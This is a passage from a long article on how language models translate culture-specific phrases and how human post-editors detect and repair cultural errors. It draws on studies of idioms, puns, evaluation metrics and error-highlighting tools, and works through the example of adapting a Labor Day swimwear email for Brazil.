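The gaps between categories are modest on a seven-point scale, and the evidence that the scores are right is limited. GPT-5-nano's rankings agreed with human rankings about as well as two professional annotators agreed with each other, but the researchers first removed cases in which the two annotators differed by more than two points, which may well have been the most debatable translations.

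The same study shows that a model can recognise a good translation of a phrase and then fail to use it. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about the culture-specific items, with one correct translation and three that were clearly wrong. One question concerned *xinyan*, a word made from the characters for "heart" and "eye", in a sentence about women who refuse to change their minds. The model correctly chose "stubbornness", but when it translated the sentence, it wrote "Women are all heart-eyed". Picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it, so a correct choice does not prove that the model could have produced the word itself. Testing a model's cultural knowledge with a quiz can therefore overstate how well it translates.

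General advice to adapt the text made little difference to cultural adaptation. A prompt to write naturally and appropriately for the new readers while preserving the purpose of the source raised GPT-4o's naturalness score from 4.61 to 4.94, but its cultural adaptation score only from 5.17 to 5.19. No model's adaptation score changed by more than about a tenth of a point. The specific briefs that Merx and colleagues used had a larger effect on suitability, perhaps because they described who was speaking to whom instead of asking for general appropriateness.

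### Famous film lines and the models of late 2026

The newest models in the studies above date from 2025. Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, tested two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on subtitles from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote in everyday conversation. The researchers used the 71 lines that won the most votes in an independent online poll of fans' favourites.

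In *Gentlemen of Fortune* (1971), a kindly kindergarten director plays the wolf in a children's show and introduces himself with a mock-menacing rhyming couplet. Russians now quote it to seem formidable or experienced. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 had the wolf say "I know a thing or two about piglets". This is accurate and fluent, but it loses the rhyme and much of the comedy, which makes it a neutralization in Han and colleagues' terms.

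Both models improved considerably when the researchers gave them a list of the famous lines with a short explanation of why each was hard to translate. Claude Opus 5.5 then rhymed "so grim and gruff" with "I know my stuff", while the reference translation that the researchers had approved does not rhyme. With the explanations, GPT-6 Sol came close to the quality of the approved translations on most of the films. The older GPT-5.2 gained less from them.

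The models could also search the web for the famous lines and write their own explanations. They found most of the lines, but their explanations improved the translations less than human-approved ones did. A language model drafted the explanations and candidate translations, and preparing the human-approved material for a film took each annotator less than a day. For texts with a few dozen decisive phrases, some of a reviewer's time may therefore be better spent preparing such material before translation than editing the output afterwards.

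These results come from unusually difficult material and depend heavily on one person's judgment. The first author approved the explanations and the English reference translations, and also judged the models' English output. Another translator might have preferred different jokes. Still, the unaided wolf translation is good evidence that a model released in the second half of 2026 can write excellent English but miss why a line matters.

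### What automatic scores overlook

Translation companies and researchers often use automatic scores because human ratings are slow and expensive. Two of the most common are BLEU and COMET. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a translation.

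Han and colleagues compared BLEU and COMET scores with human judgments of whether each translation conveyed the marked cultural phrase correctly. The correlation with human judgments was 0.30 for BLEU and 0.45 for COMET, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Both scores penalised omissions but were insensitive to literalization and over-interpretation. Of the two, only COMET partly detected neutralization.

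Automatic metrics can miss these errors partly because some of them count the words that match a reference translation. If a model mistranslates a two-word idiom in a twenty-word sentence, the other eighteen words can still match. A good translator who rewrites the whole sentence around the idiom may match far fewer. One CulT-Eval sentence describes a typical case of *guanxihu*, people who benefit from personal connections. A translation that correctly used "nepotism" received 20.3 for BLEU and 0.64 for COMET. In another sentence, the speaker is someone who "eats soft, not hard", which the reference translates as "amenable to coaxing but not coercion". A version with "better to persuasion than force" scored higher, at 32.1 and 0.83, although human evaluators judged it wrong. Many English readers might accept that version, so the human judgments are also open to dispute.

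The scores for names have the same weakness. In Lee and colleagues' study, o1-mini had the highest COMET score, 0.920, but produced an accepted Korean name only 33 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower, at 0.909, but produced one 48 percent of the time.

A translation that loses a pun can score higher than one that keeps it. Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026), in *Puns Lost in Translation*, discuss the English sentence "A skier retired because he was going downhill." A French translator wrote that the skier could not manage to *remonter la pente*, which means both to climb back up a slope and to recover from a bad period. The translator kept the joke by departing from the English wording and having the skier try to go up instead of coming down.

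The researchers compared three sets of French translations of about 300 English puns. Human annotators counted a translation as successful if it preserved the meaning and some wordplay. xCOMET is a newer metric related to COMET.

| French translations | Successful (%) | BLEU | xCOMET | Containing a known pun word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By professional translators | 100.0 | 40.4 | 76.9 | 59.9 |
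| By a 2025 system built for puns | 77.2 | 27.7 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Literal machine translations from 2023 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 76.5 | 44.0 |

BLEU gave the literal translations much higher scores than those of the system that had succeeded more than twice as often. xCOMET gave all three sets nearly the same scores. Human translators of the same pun tend to agree on the ordinary words and differ on the pun itself, so a literal translation can match the part where the references agree.

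The last column contains the researchers' alternative, which checks only the place where the joke occurs. For a pun about old photographers losing their focus, they listed the words that carried the double meaning in human translations, such as *objectif*, which means both "lens" and "goal". A new translation passes if it contains any word on the list. Across 12 sets of translations, the percentage that passed had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human judgments. The researchers made nine of these sets by mixing professional and literal translations, so the agreement may be lower on ordinary output. The method also rejects good puns that no earlier translator thought of. For example, it missed a joke about a flower business *en pleine floraison*, "in full bloom", because the list contained only other words for blooming.

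Restricting an ordinary score to the difficult passages does not solve the problem. Zamaraeva and colleagues used CometKiwi, a version of COMET designed for quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is from the source text and the translation alone, without a human reference. For one film, they ranked the translations that GPT-6 Sol produced with different kinds of help. The correlation between CometKiwi's ranking and the human one was −0.38 for the whole subtitles and −0.81 for the famous lines alone. On the famous lines, which mattered most, CometKiwi therefore tended to give higher scores to the versions that the human judge liked less. Each ranking covered only a handful of kinds of help, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the scores gave no useful guidance about the jokes.

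### Scoring a translation against an explanation

Han and colleagues propose a score called ACRE, short for Anchored Cultural Realization Evaluation. It compares the translation with the one-sentence explanation of the cultural phrase:

ACRE = V × (α × F + β × C)

V, for validity, is 1 if the translation conveys the meaning given in the explanation and 0 if it does not. F, for fidelity, is a score from 1 to 5 for how much of the phrase's meaning and force the translation keeps. C, for clarity, is a score from 1 to 5 for how clear the translation is to a reader who knows nothing about Chinese culture. The weights α and β depend on the kind of phrase. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, makes all of these assessments.

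Because V multiplies everything else, a translation with the wrong meaning receives 0 however well it reads, as the sentence about being raised without medicine would. If the two weights are both one half and "speak of the devil" receives 5 for fidelity and 5 for clarity, its ACRE score is 5. A version that kept Cao Cao could still pass the validity check, since the instructions tell the model not to reject literal translations at that step, but it should lose points for fidelity and clarity.

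Under the model, the translation of an institution, object or place also has to refer to exactly the same thing, while the wording of an idiom or piece of slang may change completely if it keeps its effect. These rules would allow "speak of the devil" but not the banjo.

Han and colleagues define over-interpretation, one of the errors on their list, broadly enough to include any added cultural explanation, but their instructions for scoring clarity reward short explanations such as "Kang, a heated brick bed". Such an explanation might help the reader of a travel guide but annoy the reader of a novel. A client who wants consistent work would need to tell post-editors when to add one.

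ACRE's correlation with the human judgments was 0.68, well above COMET's 0.45. The researchers also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using only translations by Qwen3-8B. On that smaller test, the full method's correlation was 0.88. Removing the human reference translation lowered it only to 0.85, but removing the explanation of what the phrase meant lowered it to 0.62.

BLEU and COMET did not have those explanations, so part of ACRE's advantage comes from having more information. That information also takes work to supply. The CulT-Eval annotators had already found and explained every cultural phrase, but a client's text has nothing marked. Before anyone could use ACRE on a new marketing email, a person or a model would have to identify "brie mine" as a pun.

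## How post-editors find cultural errors and how many they miss

Post-editors have to notice a cultural error before they can correct it, and noticing seems to be the harder part. Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, asked nine people to revise a mobile operator's advertisement that a human had translated from Spanish into Danish. Six were in the final semester of a translation master's programme, and three had recently graduated. The 514-word text contained 45 errors, some made by the original translator and some planted by the researchers. The revisers had 40 minutes and could use dictionaries and the internet. The researchers recorded their screens and interviewed them afterwards.

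With nine people and 45 errors, there were 405 chances to notice something. The revisers did so 206 times, a detection rate of 51 percent, and on 191 of those occasions they changed the text. They rarely noticed a problem and left it alone. Ipsen and Dam report that earlier studies of experienced revisers found similar rates. The rate depended heavily on the type of error:

| Type of error | Times noticed | Detection rate (%) |
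|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 23 of 27 | 85 |
| Idiom | 28 of 45 | 62 |
| Accuracy | 27 of 54 | 50 |
| Completeness | 9 of 18 | 50 |
| Spelling | 22 of 54 | 41 |
| Tailoring to the readers | 6 of 18 | 33 |
| Facts | 6 of 18 | 33 |

The category closest to cultural error is tailoring to the readers, and the revisers missed these errors two times out of three. The text contained only two of them, so a different pair might have given a very different figure. The revisers caught errors of idiom more often, perhaps because an unidiomatic phrase is easier to notice than a sentence that sounds fine but is pitched at the wrong readers.

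### Six steps for finding cultural errors

Most advice on revision concerns errors in general, but a post-editor looking for cultural errors can extend it into six steps: establish the audience and purpose, read the translation as its reader would, compare it with the source, mark what it assumes, check local usage, and consult a second reader. Researchers have tested different ways of reading and comparing, but none of the experiments below tested the whole procedure.

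Ipsen and Dam's revisers had the client's original instructions, which did not say who would read the advertisement or where it would appear. That may be one reason they missed so many tailoring errors. A post-editor who isn't told this should ask the client and write down the answer in a sentence, such as "adults in Mexico who will skim this email on their phones". Such a sentence makes the problem with the Labor Day offer in the swimwear email much easier to see.

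The post-editor should then read the translation without looking at the source. Brian Mossop, whose textbook supplied the error categories for Ipsen and Dam's experiment, recommends this because the wording of the source can distort a reviser's judgment of the translation. Someone who has just read "rubber duckies" in English already knows what *patitos de hule* is meant to suggest, and may find the Spanish clearer than a viewer in Mexico would. Reading the translation alone can reveal literal idioms, puzzling references, jokes that aren't funny, and a tone that is too familiar or too stiff.

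Ipsen and Dam's results give this advice some support. The five revisers who looked at the translation first, either as a whole text or sentence by sentence, noticed between 49 and 80 percent of the errors, while the four who looked at the source first noticed between 38 and 47 percent. But the revisers chose their own methods, so the more capable ones may have preferred to start with the translation. The lowest scorer among the five also noticed only one more error than the highest scorer among the four. Many translation programs make the recommended order harder to follow because they put each source sentence to the left of its translation, where readers of English or Spanish start.

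Reading the translation alone works much less well than comparing it with the source. Mossop's 2007 review, *Empirical studies of revision*, describes an experiment in which the same people revised translations with and without the source. In the English-to-French part, they left 890 errors uncorrected without the source and 727 with it. Without the source, they corrected only 81 errors and introduced 89 new ones. Comparison also produced translations that better suited their purpose and readers. This is surprising because a reviser who ignores the source is in the same position as the reader.

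Comparing the translation with the source is the most reliable way to find an omission, such as a missing detail that the concert tickets were for standing room. It also exposes phrases with the wrong meaning, explanations that the author never wrote, and bland substitutes such as "bed" for *kang*. *Revising Translations* (Rasmussen and Schjoldager, 2011) reports that Danish translation companies usually have a reviser read the translation without the source and then compare the two more or less fully.

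A post-editor can do both and still see nothing wrong, because the source and the translation may rely on the same knowledge, which only the first readers have. Eye-tracking research suggests why such errors are easy to overlook. *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT* (Schaeffer, 2022) compared 30 professional translators at the European Commission with 30 translation students at the University of Mainz. Each person checked 81 machine-translated sentences, each with one error or none, while equipment recorded their eye movements and keystrokes.

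Errors affected how long participants first looked at a word, and this effect did not depend measurably on their competence as translators. More competent participants tended to start correcting an error sooner after a short first look and later after a long one, while less competent participants showed the opposite pattern. Schaeffer treated a correction as proof that a participant had recognised an error, so the results provide little information about errors that participants missed.

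Schaeffer interprets the first look as a largely automatic comparison between the text and what the reader expects to come next. A wrong word violates those expectations, but *patitos de hule* may not, because it is a correct name for the toy in Mexican Spanish. The experiment used isolated sentences and did not test cultural errors, so extending the interpretation to them is speculative. If the extension is right, post-editors cannot rely on noticing cultural errors automatically and have to look for them deliberately.

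One way to find cultural errors is to mark every phrase that works only if readers already know or accept something, and write down what that is. For example, readers need to know the English phrase "be mine" to understand "Will you brie mine?". If an email addresses a supervisor by first name, readers need to accept that employees may do so. The post-editor can then ask whether the intended readers know or accept these things.

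For some of those questions, the post-editor needs to research local usage. Shops, newspapers and official websites in the readers' country show what people there call a product or a film. This helps with regional vocabulary, names and forms of address. It helps less with jokes, because seeing a phrase on a Korean website does not show that a Korean customer would find it funny in an advertisement.

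A second reader can help with jokes and with anything the post-editor knows too well. The best choice is someone who lives among the intended readers and has not seen the source. An open question such as "What is this notice comparing the pollution to, and why?" reveals more than "Is *patitos de hule* all right?", because with the latter the reader knows where to look and may say yes just to be polite. If the second reader is puzzled, the post-editor can check the source to see whether the author intended the effect.

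A second reader adds more when the two people miss different errors. If each independently noticed a third of the errors of tailoring, as Ipsen and Dam's revisers did on average, together they would notice about 56 percent. The gain is likely to be smaller for two people with similar training, because an error that is hard for one to notice is often hard for the other.

### Translators, specialists and local residents

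The second reader need not be a translator, since someone who knows the subject or lives among the readers may notice errors that a trained linguist would miss. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared 16 specialists in language technology with four translators and linguists, a group that could include students and teachers of translation. Both groups corrected French machine translations of English research abstracts about language technology. They had to make the text suitable for a French-language journal without using another translation system. The researchers then annotated 24 abstracts that both groups had edited.

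The specialists properly corrected 255 of 353 faulty passages, or 72 percent, and the translators corrected 194 of 358, or 54 percent. Most of the difference came from faulty passages that people left unchanged, 68 for the specialists and 131 for the translators. The specialists' versions averaged 1.6 terminology errors per text, compared with 2.6 in the translators' versions. On a quality scale where 100 meant no errors, the machine translations averaged 61.7, the translators' versions 77.9 and the specialists' versions 87.2.

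This does not show that specialists are generally better post-editors, because the researchers had encouraged them to correct translations of their own papers, and authors know what their sentences mean and which terms their French colleagues use. The translator group was also very small. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have followed the usual advice to make only necessary changes, or may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors. The specialists edited more freely. They changed 132 passages that were already correct and made 33 of them worse, while the translators changed 75 and made 26 worse. The translators' versions were more faithful to the source, and the specialists more often left something out or translated too literally.

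A similar division of labour makes sense for cultural errors, although the experiment did not cover them. A resident of Taiwan can recognise a mainland word as quickly as a language technologist recognises a wrong technical term. But a resident who cannot read the source cannot tell that the translation has lost a joke. A translator can compare the two texts but may have lived abroad for twenty years or come from a region that uses different words.

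Being a native speaker is therefore a weak qualification on its own. Van Doren and colleagues' raters all lived in the country concerned, yet they often disagreed about puns and idioms. A single resident can settle whether people in Mexico City use a word, but one person's reaction to a joke is much less reliable evidence of how other customers will respond.

A good way to check a marketing email would be to have a translator compare the translation with the source and a local resident read only the translation. A medical leaflet may also need someone who knows the subject. Whoever has the final say needs to see all the comments, because a resident may recommend a change that contradicts the source, and a specialist may prefer a term that patients don't understand.

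### Trust in a fluent draft

Even a qualified post-editor may look less closely at a text that reads well or that someone else appears to have checked. Zouhar, Popel and colleagues (2021) studied the second possibility in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*. Post-editors corrected the output of several translation systems, and reviewers then checked the results. The researchers also sent one system's raw output directly to the reviewers, partly to see whether people behaved differently when asked to review a text rather than correct a machine's draft.

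The reviewers changed this raw output less than they changed some translations that post-editors had already corrected. They may have trusted it because they expected a finished text, but it may also have been better than some of the edited versions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give two groups the same translation and tell only one group that a human had already checked it.

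Post-editors can also miss a fluent error of meaning because they are focused on correcting more obvious problems in the same sentence. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) calls this the "telephone game" effect, after the game in which a message changes as players whisper it from person to person. In one example, the machine changed the name of a piece of software, and the post-editors left the wrong name in place.

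This observation comes from finished post-edits, so it does not prove that the obvious problems caused people to miss the subtle ones. If they did, a cultural error in a grammatical phrase would be easy to miss for the same reason. A draft with no grammatical mistakes should leave post-editors more time for other problems, but they may also assume it needs little checking. These studies do not show which effect is stronger.

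In interviews with 19 professional translators for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), several said that machine translation and language models were encroaching on the human work of verification. Their concern is credible, but the interviews don't measure how many errors translators miss, and the experiments with planted errors suggest that people are poor judges of how many they miss themselves.

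### Anchoring to the machine's wording

A draft can also influence post-editors who read it critically. Psychologists call the tendency to stay too close to a starting point *anchoring*. In post-editing, the starting point is the machine's wording, and the post-editor may repair it without considering how someone in the readers' country would express the idea.

Post-edited texts retain traces of the machine draft. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites three studies that support this. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) cites a study of literary texts in which the post-edited versions were closer in style to the machine translations than to human ones. That study covered an earlier generation of translation systems, and researchers know less about the style of post-edited language model output.

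*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how post-editors can lose an idiom when they stay close to the machine's draft. The English sentence was about why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps. The machine translated the idiom into Italian as *fare un salto in più*, literally "make one more jump". Of the four post-edited versions in the paper, three replaced the jump with one or more extra "steps", which makes sense but keeps the draft's structure and loses the idiom. The fourth used *fare i salti mortali*, literally "do somersaults", an Italian idiom for going to great lengths.

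The fourth version also contains a jump, so the draft may have suggested the better idiom. Four versions of one sentence cannot show how often anchoring occurs, and the other three may have another explanation. Post-editing guidelines commonly call for as few changes as possible, so a translator may think of a better idiom but leave it out because the repaired sentence is already acceptable. To distinguish anchoring from following the guidelines, researchers could give two groups of translators the same draft, asking one group to make minimal changes and the other to produce the best text they can.

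Different instructions from the client should help a translator who is holding back, but they may not help one who never thought of another wording. That translator might do better to read the source sentence and sketch a translation before looking at the draft. This conflicts with Mossop's advice to read the translation first, so it is probably worth doing only for slogans, jokes and other short passages where the wording matters most.

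### Whether more time would help

There is only limited evidence that revisers miss errors because they lack time. A few of Ipsen and Dam's revisers noticed errors but left them uncorrected, and lack of time was one of the reasons they gave. Even if it explained every such case, it would account for only 15 of the 405 chances. The 40-minute limit may also have made the revisers read less carefully, but the study could not detect this because everyone had the same limit.

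In *Smarter edits?* (Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professional translators had no time limit but still left more than a third of the planted errors uncorrected when they worked without highlights. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast post-editors worked and how much they improved quality, but this may only be because skilled people work faster. None of these studies gave comparable post-editors different deadlines, so they cannot show how much a tight deadline reduces quality.

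Extra time seems most useful when an error requires work outside the text, such as looking up a film's local title or waiting for a resident to answer a question. Van Tellingen and colleagues let their translators use any resources they needed but told them not to spend too much time on polishing or research. A client who sets the same rule for a marketing email may cut short the research that would reveal a cultural error.

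### Sixteen planted errors in English–Dutch translations

Van Tellingen and colleagues tested whether software could direct post-editors to errors. They used four news texts and four biomedical texts, each about 200 words long, which a language model called xTower had translated from English into Dutch. They planted two critical errors in every text. Each error reversed a negation, left out something important or seriously changed the meaning.

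Each translator corrected two texts in each of four conditions. In the first, the translator saw an ordinary draft. In the second, xCOMET highlighted suspected errors. In the third, the highlights marked what xTower had changed when asked to correct the draft. The fourth used the same highlights and also displayed xTower's suggested correction when the translator moved the mouse over one. The researchers rotated the texts so that each appeared in every condition.

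Without highlights, the translators fixed 62.5 percent of the planted errors. They fixed 90.6 percent with either kind of highlight and 84.4 percent with suggested corrections. Eight translators each met four planted errors per condition, so the percentages correspond to 20, 29, 29 and 27 out of 32. The study prints different counts beside the percentages, but the percentages fit the design. Highlights and suggestions differ by only two errors, which could easily be due to chance.

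These results overstate what the software could do without help. xCOMET detected only 11 of the 16 planted errors and xTower only 10, and the researchers highlighted the others by hand. If translators fixed 90.6 percent of the errors that the software found and 62.5 percent of the rest, they would fix about 80 to 82 percent overall with automatic highlights alone. The true figure could be lower if people pay less attention to text without highlights.

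The assistance made no measurable difference to speed or to overall quality as judged by one experienced translator. Highlights can therefore help with a few serious errors without changing the average score of a text. Three translators felt that highlights slowed them down, mainly because they had to identify and remove the incorrect ones.

Five of the eight translators thought the highlights made no difference to whether they spotted errors, but the group fixed nine more planted errors with either kind of highlight than without. Seven thought the suggested corrections helped them detect errors, but the corrections produced no better results than the highlights alone. A company that asks its translators whether a tool helps them find errors may therefore get a misleading answer. Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) report in *TRANSLATIONCORRECT* that 12 volunteers found annotation less demanding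 with a tool that predicted errors than with a spreadsheet, but they did not measure whether the volunteers found more errors.

The news results may be more relevant to culture, because news contains more varied and idiomatic language than biomedical writing. In the news texts, post-editing cut major errors from an average of 0.62 per sentence to 0.10, but minor errors hardly changed, going from 1.14 to 1.13. In the biomedical texts, minor errors fell from 0.76 to 0.56. Some of the minor errors in the edited news texts may have been new, or left over from major errors that a translator only partly repaired. Still, a post-editor who removes most major errors can leave many minor ones, and an awkward idiom or a slightly wrong tone is likely to count as minor.

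### Highlights in QE4PE

Sarti and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 42 professional translators. Six first corrected the machine translations to provide one set of highlights, 24 others corrected them in the main experiment, and the remaining 12 judged the quality of the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated from English into Italian or Dutch by Meta's NLLB, an open translation model that covers 200 languages.

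The 24 translators worked in four conditions, with three per condition in each language. One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights wherever at least two of the three earlier post-editors had changed the text. The third saw highlights from xCOMET, and the fourth saw highlights where NLLB's output had high model uncertainty. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, including reversed statements, wrong numbers and wrong acronyms.

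| Help given to the post-editor | Planted errors fixed, van Tellingen and colleagues (%) | Planted errors fixed, Sarti and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 44 |
| Highlights from xCOMET | 90.6 | 60 |
| Highlights from xTower's corrections | 90.6 | not tested |
| The same highlights with suggested corrections | 84.4 | not tested |
| Highlights from earlier human edits | not tested | 63 |
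| Highlights from the translation model's uncertainty | not tested | 60 |

Highlights helped in both experiments, but the gain was smaller in QE4PE. One reason may be that xCOMET marked only 62 percent of the planted errors, and Sarti and colleagues did not add highlights by hand where the software had missed one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the highlights based on NLLB's uncertainty marked all 13 errors in both languages, and the translators still fixed only 60 percent of them.

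False alarms may have weakened the effect. Translators with either kind of automatic highlight changed only about a fifth to a quarter of the highlighted text. Some said the highlights distracted them or were too inaccurate to rely on. Better highlights would not necessarily solve this, since translators fixed only 63 percent of the planted errors even with highlights based on human edits.

Translators also responded to the highlights differently in the two languages. Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less than those without. Each condition had only three people, so these differences may reflect individual habits. A company should therefore test highlights with its own post-editors before assuming the highlights will help.

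Van Tellingen and colleagues planted no cultural errors, and most of the errors planted in QE4PE were not cultural either, but two came close. In a social media post about the video game *The Last of Us*, the researchers replaced the title with a literal translation (*L'ultimo di noi* in Italian). Five of the six translators who worked without highlights corrected it, as did all 18 who had highlights. The other error was also a name translated literally, and only three of the six without highlights corrected it. None of those six corrected any of three wrong acronyms.

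Most translators probably recognised the title at once because the game is famous, but an unfamiliar name or acronym looks plausible unless the post-editor checks it. The same is probably true of cultural errors. A Mexican post-editor may immediately notice the wrong title for a well-known film but miss the rubber ducks.

QE4PE also contains some evidence about register errors that the machine made by itself. In the sample that other translators annotated, the Italian drafts contained eight register errors, and the versions edited without highlights averaged three. The Dutch drafts contained two, and the edited versions again averaged three. These numbers are too small to give a reliable detection rate, and annotators may disagree about register.

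None of these experiments planted a range of cultural errors and counted how many of them professional post-editors found. Ipsen and Dam's study came closest, with two tailoring errors, but it used a human translation and novice revisers. A better test would plant several kinds of cultural error in fluent language model drafts, after residents of the readers' country had confirmed that each one misleads, offends or puzzles them. It would also vary whether post-editors receive a description of the audience.

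## How post-editors correct a culturally wrong translation

A post-editor who finds a cultural error can usually correct it in several ways. Fernández Guerra (2012), in *Translating culture*, gives six Spanish versions of "Taste this Christmas pudding". One keeps the English name of the dish, one translates it word for word as *pudín de Navidad*, and one describes it as a Christmas sweet made with candied fruit and brandy. Another calls it just a *dulce* (sweet), and a fifth omits the noun, leaving *Prueba esto* ("Taste this"). The sixth replaces the pudding with *turrón*, a nougat that Spaniards eat at Christmas. All six are correct Spanish, but a reader who wants to bake the pudding needs a different version from one reading a novel in which a character eats it.

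### Choosing a repair

Translation scholars have compiled long lists of such repairs. Two of the best known are by Peter Newmark, in *A Textbook of Translation* (1988), and Franco Aixelá, whose 1996 essay on culture-specific items lists eleven. Their nearest terms for five of the Spanish puddings are these:

| Repair | Newmark's term | Aixelá's term | The pudding in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the foreign word | Transference | Repetition | *Christmas pudding* |
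| Explain it | Descriptive equivalent | Gloss, in the text or in a note | *dulce navideño hecho de frutas confitadas y coñac* |
| Generalise | Functional equivalent | Universalisation | *dulce* |
| Replace it with a local equivalent | Cultural equivalent | Naturalisation | *turrón* |
| Omit it | None specific to culture | Deletion | *Prueba esto* |

Aixelá arranged his procedures by how far they move from the source culture, from repeating the foreign word to replacing or deleting it. At least one later scholar doubted that anyone can rank them this way. Dickins (2012), in *The translation of culturally specific items*, gives curry as an example of the difficulty. It came to Britain from India, but millions of British people now eat it, so it is hard to say which culture it belongs to.

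The same term can also mean different things in different lists. Newmark uses "naturalisation" for adapting a borrowed word to the new language, as French does with *thatchérisme*, while Aixelá uses it for replacing the item with one from the readers' own culture. A client who asks for naturalisation could get either. The lists are therefore more useful as a reminder of the options than as instructions to a post-editor, who still has to decide which repair suits the passage.

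Keeping the foreign term and explaining it is right when readers need to know about that exact thing. An employer reading a French applicant's CV needs the word *baccalauréat* because that is the qualification the applicant holds. Newmark's explanation, "French secondary school leaving exam", is short enough to put in brackets after it. Longer explanations spoil jokes and risk over-interpreting the text.

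A more general word works when readers only need to know what the item does. Newmark's example is *machete*, which a translator can reduce to "knife" if a character is cutting a rope. The same change would be a serious mistake in a police report, where the size of the blade matters. Han and colleagues call this error neutralization, and a later reader is unlikely to notice it because the word "knife" doesn't seem odd.

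A local equivalent works when the original item is only an example that another could replace. Newmark suggests replacing the French *le cyclisme* with cricket for British readers or baseball for American ones, since all three are popular national sports. The replacement fails if the next sentence describes the athletes climbing the Alps. According to Fernández Guerra, such adaptation can be necessary in advertising slogans and children's stories. It would be useless in a recipe for *turrón*, because a reader can't make *turrón* from instructions for Christmas pudding.

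When a phrase matters for its effect rather than its literal meaning, the post-editor can look for different words with the same effect. Dickins gives the example of strangers in China who greet each other and then ask how many people are in the other's family. An English translator may replace the question with a remark about the weather, a usual topic between British strangers. But if a census official asks the question, the answer matters and a remark about the weather would be absurd.

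In *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022), a machine translated the exclamation "Good gravy, no!" into Dutch as *Mooie jus, nee!*, which literally means "Nice gravy, no!" Both Dutch reviewers changed it to *Goeie grutten*, a mild exclamation that literally refers to groats. A replacement like this can introduce the wrong register if it sounds older or coarser than the speaker. Sometimes the target language has no equivalent phrase. In many Arabic-speaking countries, people wish comfort to someone who has just had a haircut, but English has no set phrase for this.

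Omitting a phrase is safest when it adds nothing to the passage or would mislead readers. Fernández Guerra says that translators seldom omit cultural terms, and that when they do, it is mostly to avoid repetition, misleading information or unnatural wording. Readers will not notice an omission, so a post-editor should tell the client when it removes information.

The post-editor should ask the client when a repair would change a fact, a date or a promise, or when the source leaves out something the translation needs, such as which side of the family an uncle is on. An open question may not help, because the client often knows less about the readers than the post-editor does. A better approach is to send two versions and explain how readers are likely to take each. Without the explanation, the client may choose the version that looks closest to the English.

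### A Labor Day email for Brazil

A swimwear email from Van Doren and colleagues' tests shows how these repairs compete. Its subject line is "late Summer, full throttle", and it begins "Labor Day is here! PACK YOUR BEACH BAG!" The American holiday falls on the first Monday in September, at the end of summer. Brazil's Labour Day is on 1 May, in autumn, and early September is the end of winter there.

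The Portuguese name for the holiday is *Dia do Trabalho*, so a post-editor who compares the draft with the source will find that the machine has translated it correctly. A Brazilian customer who receives the email in September will still wonder why a company is announcing a May holiday and packing for the beach in winter. These are the main candidates for a new opening:

| Repair | Opening in Portuguese | What is still wrong |
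|---|---|---|
| Translate literally | *O Dia do Trabalho chegou!* | The holiday is on 1 May, and neither May nor September is late summer |
| Keep and explain | *O Labor Day, que encerra o verão americano, chegou!* | Brazilians have no holiday that day and no summer to finish |
| Generalise to "the holiday" | *O feriado chegou!* | There has to be a holiday, and the subject line is still about late summer |
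| Use the Brazilian holiday nearest in date | *O 7 de Setembro chegou!* | Independence Day gives people a day off at the end of winter |
| Use a Brazilian holiday in the same season | *O Carnaval chegou!* | This is true only in February or early March |
| Omit the holiday | *Prepare a bolsa de praia!* | The rest of the email still describes summer |

Replacing Labor Day with Brazil's Independence Day would leave the subject line wrong about the season everywhere in Brazil. An editor might be tempted to do so because the holidays are so close, and in 2026 both fell on Monday 7 September. Some customers on the north-eastern coast, where people can swim all year, might well spend the day at the beach, but early September is often too cold for that in the far south.

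Changing or deleting the opening cannot solve this, because the whole email depends on the season. It describes warm sand and a high sun, followed by the phrase "summer comes alive". The American version works because a holiday, the end of summer and the sending date coincide. In Brazil they do not coincide in September, so renaming the holiday would not help.

The post-editor cannot tell from the English text when the Brazilian version will go out or whether the company will have swimwear to sell there at the time, so they have to ask the client. The best fix may be to delay publication until February, if the client can wait. *Carnaval* can then replace Labor Day, and most of the draft can stay as it is because the warm sand and late summer it describes will match the season in Brazil.

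If the email has to go out in September, the client could announce the coming season instead, perhaps with *O verão vem aí*, "Summer is on its way". The post-editor would then have to rewrite the beach scene as something to look forward to. This changes the sales message from wearing a swimsuit one last time to buying one for the new season, so the client should approve it. Keeping "Labor Day" with an explanation makes sense only for particular readers, such as Brazilians who live in Florida.

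The email also ends with a pun on "sure enough" ("shore enough, this is your moment!"). The post-editor can look for a Portuguese pun about the sea or use a plain sentence. That choice can wait until the client has chosen the date, because a joke about the last days of summer wouldn't work in a September version.

### Earlier experiments with edited drafts

The swimwear email raises the question of whether a post-editor can depart far enough from a machine's draft. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral studied this with literary translators before language models were common. In their first experiment, published in 2020, a professional translator judged Catalan versions of a short crime story and found the unaided translation more creative than the post-edited one. Their 2022 article reports a larger experiment with Kurt Vonnegut's 2,548-word story *2BR02B*.

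Two professional translators translated the story into Catalan and two into Dutch. Each translated one half from scratch and post-edited a draft of the other half from a neural system that the researchers had trained on novels. The researchers marked 185 passages that seemed to call for more than routine translation, including idioms, puns and cultural references. Five other literary translators then reviewed the results without knowing how they had been produced.

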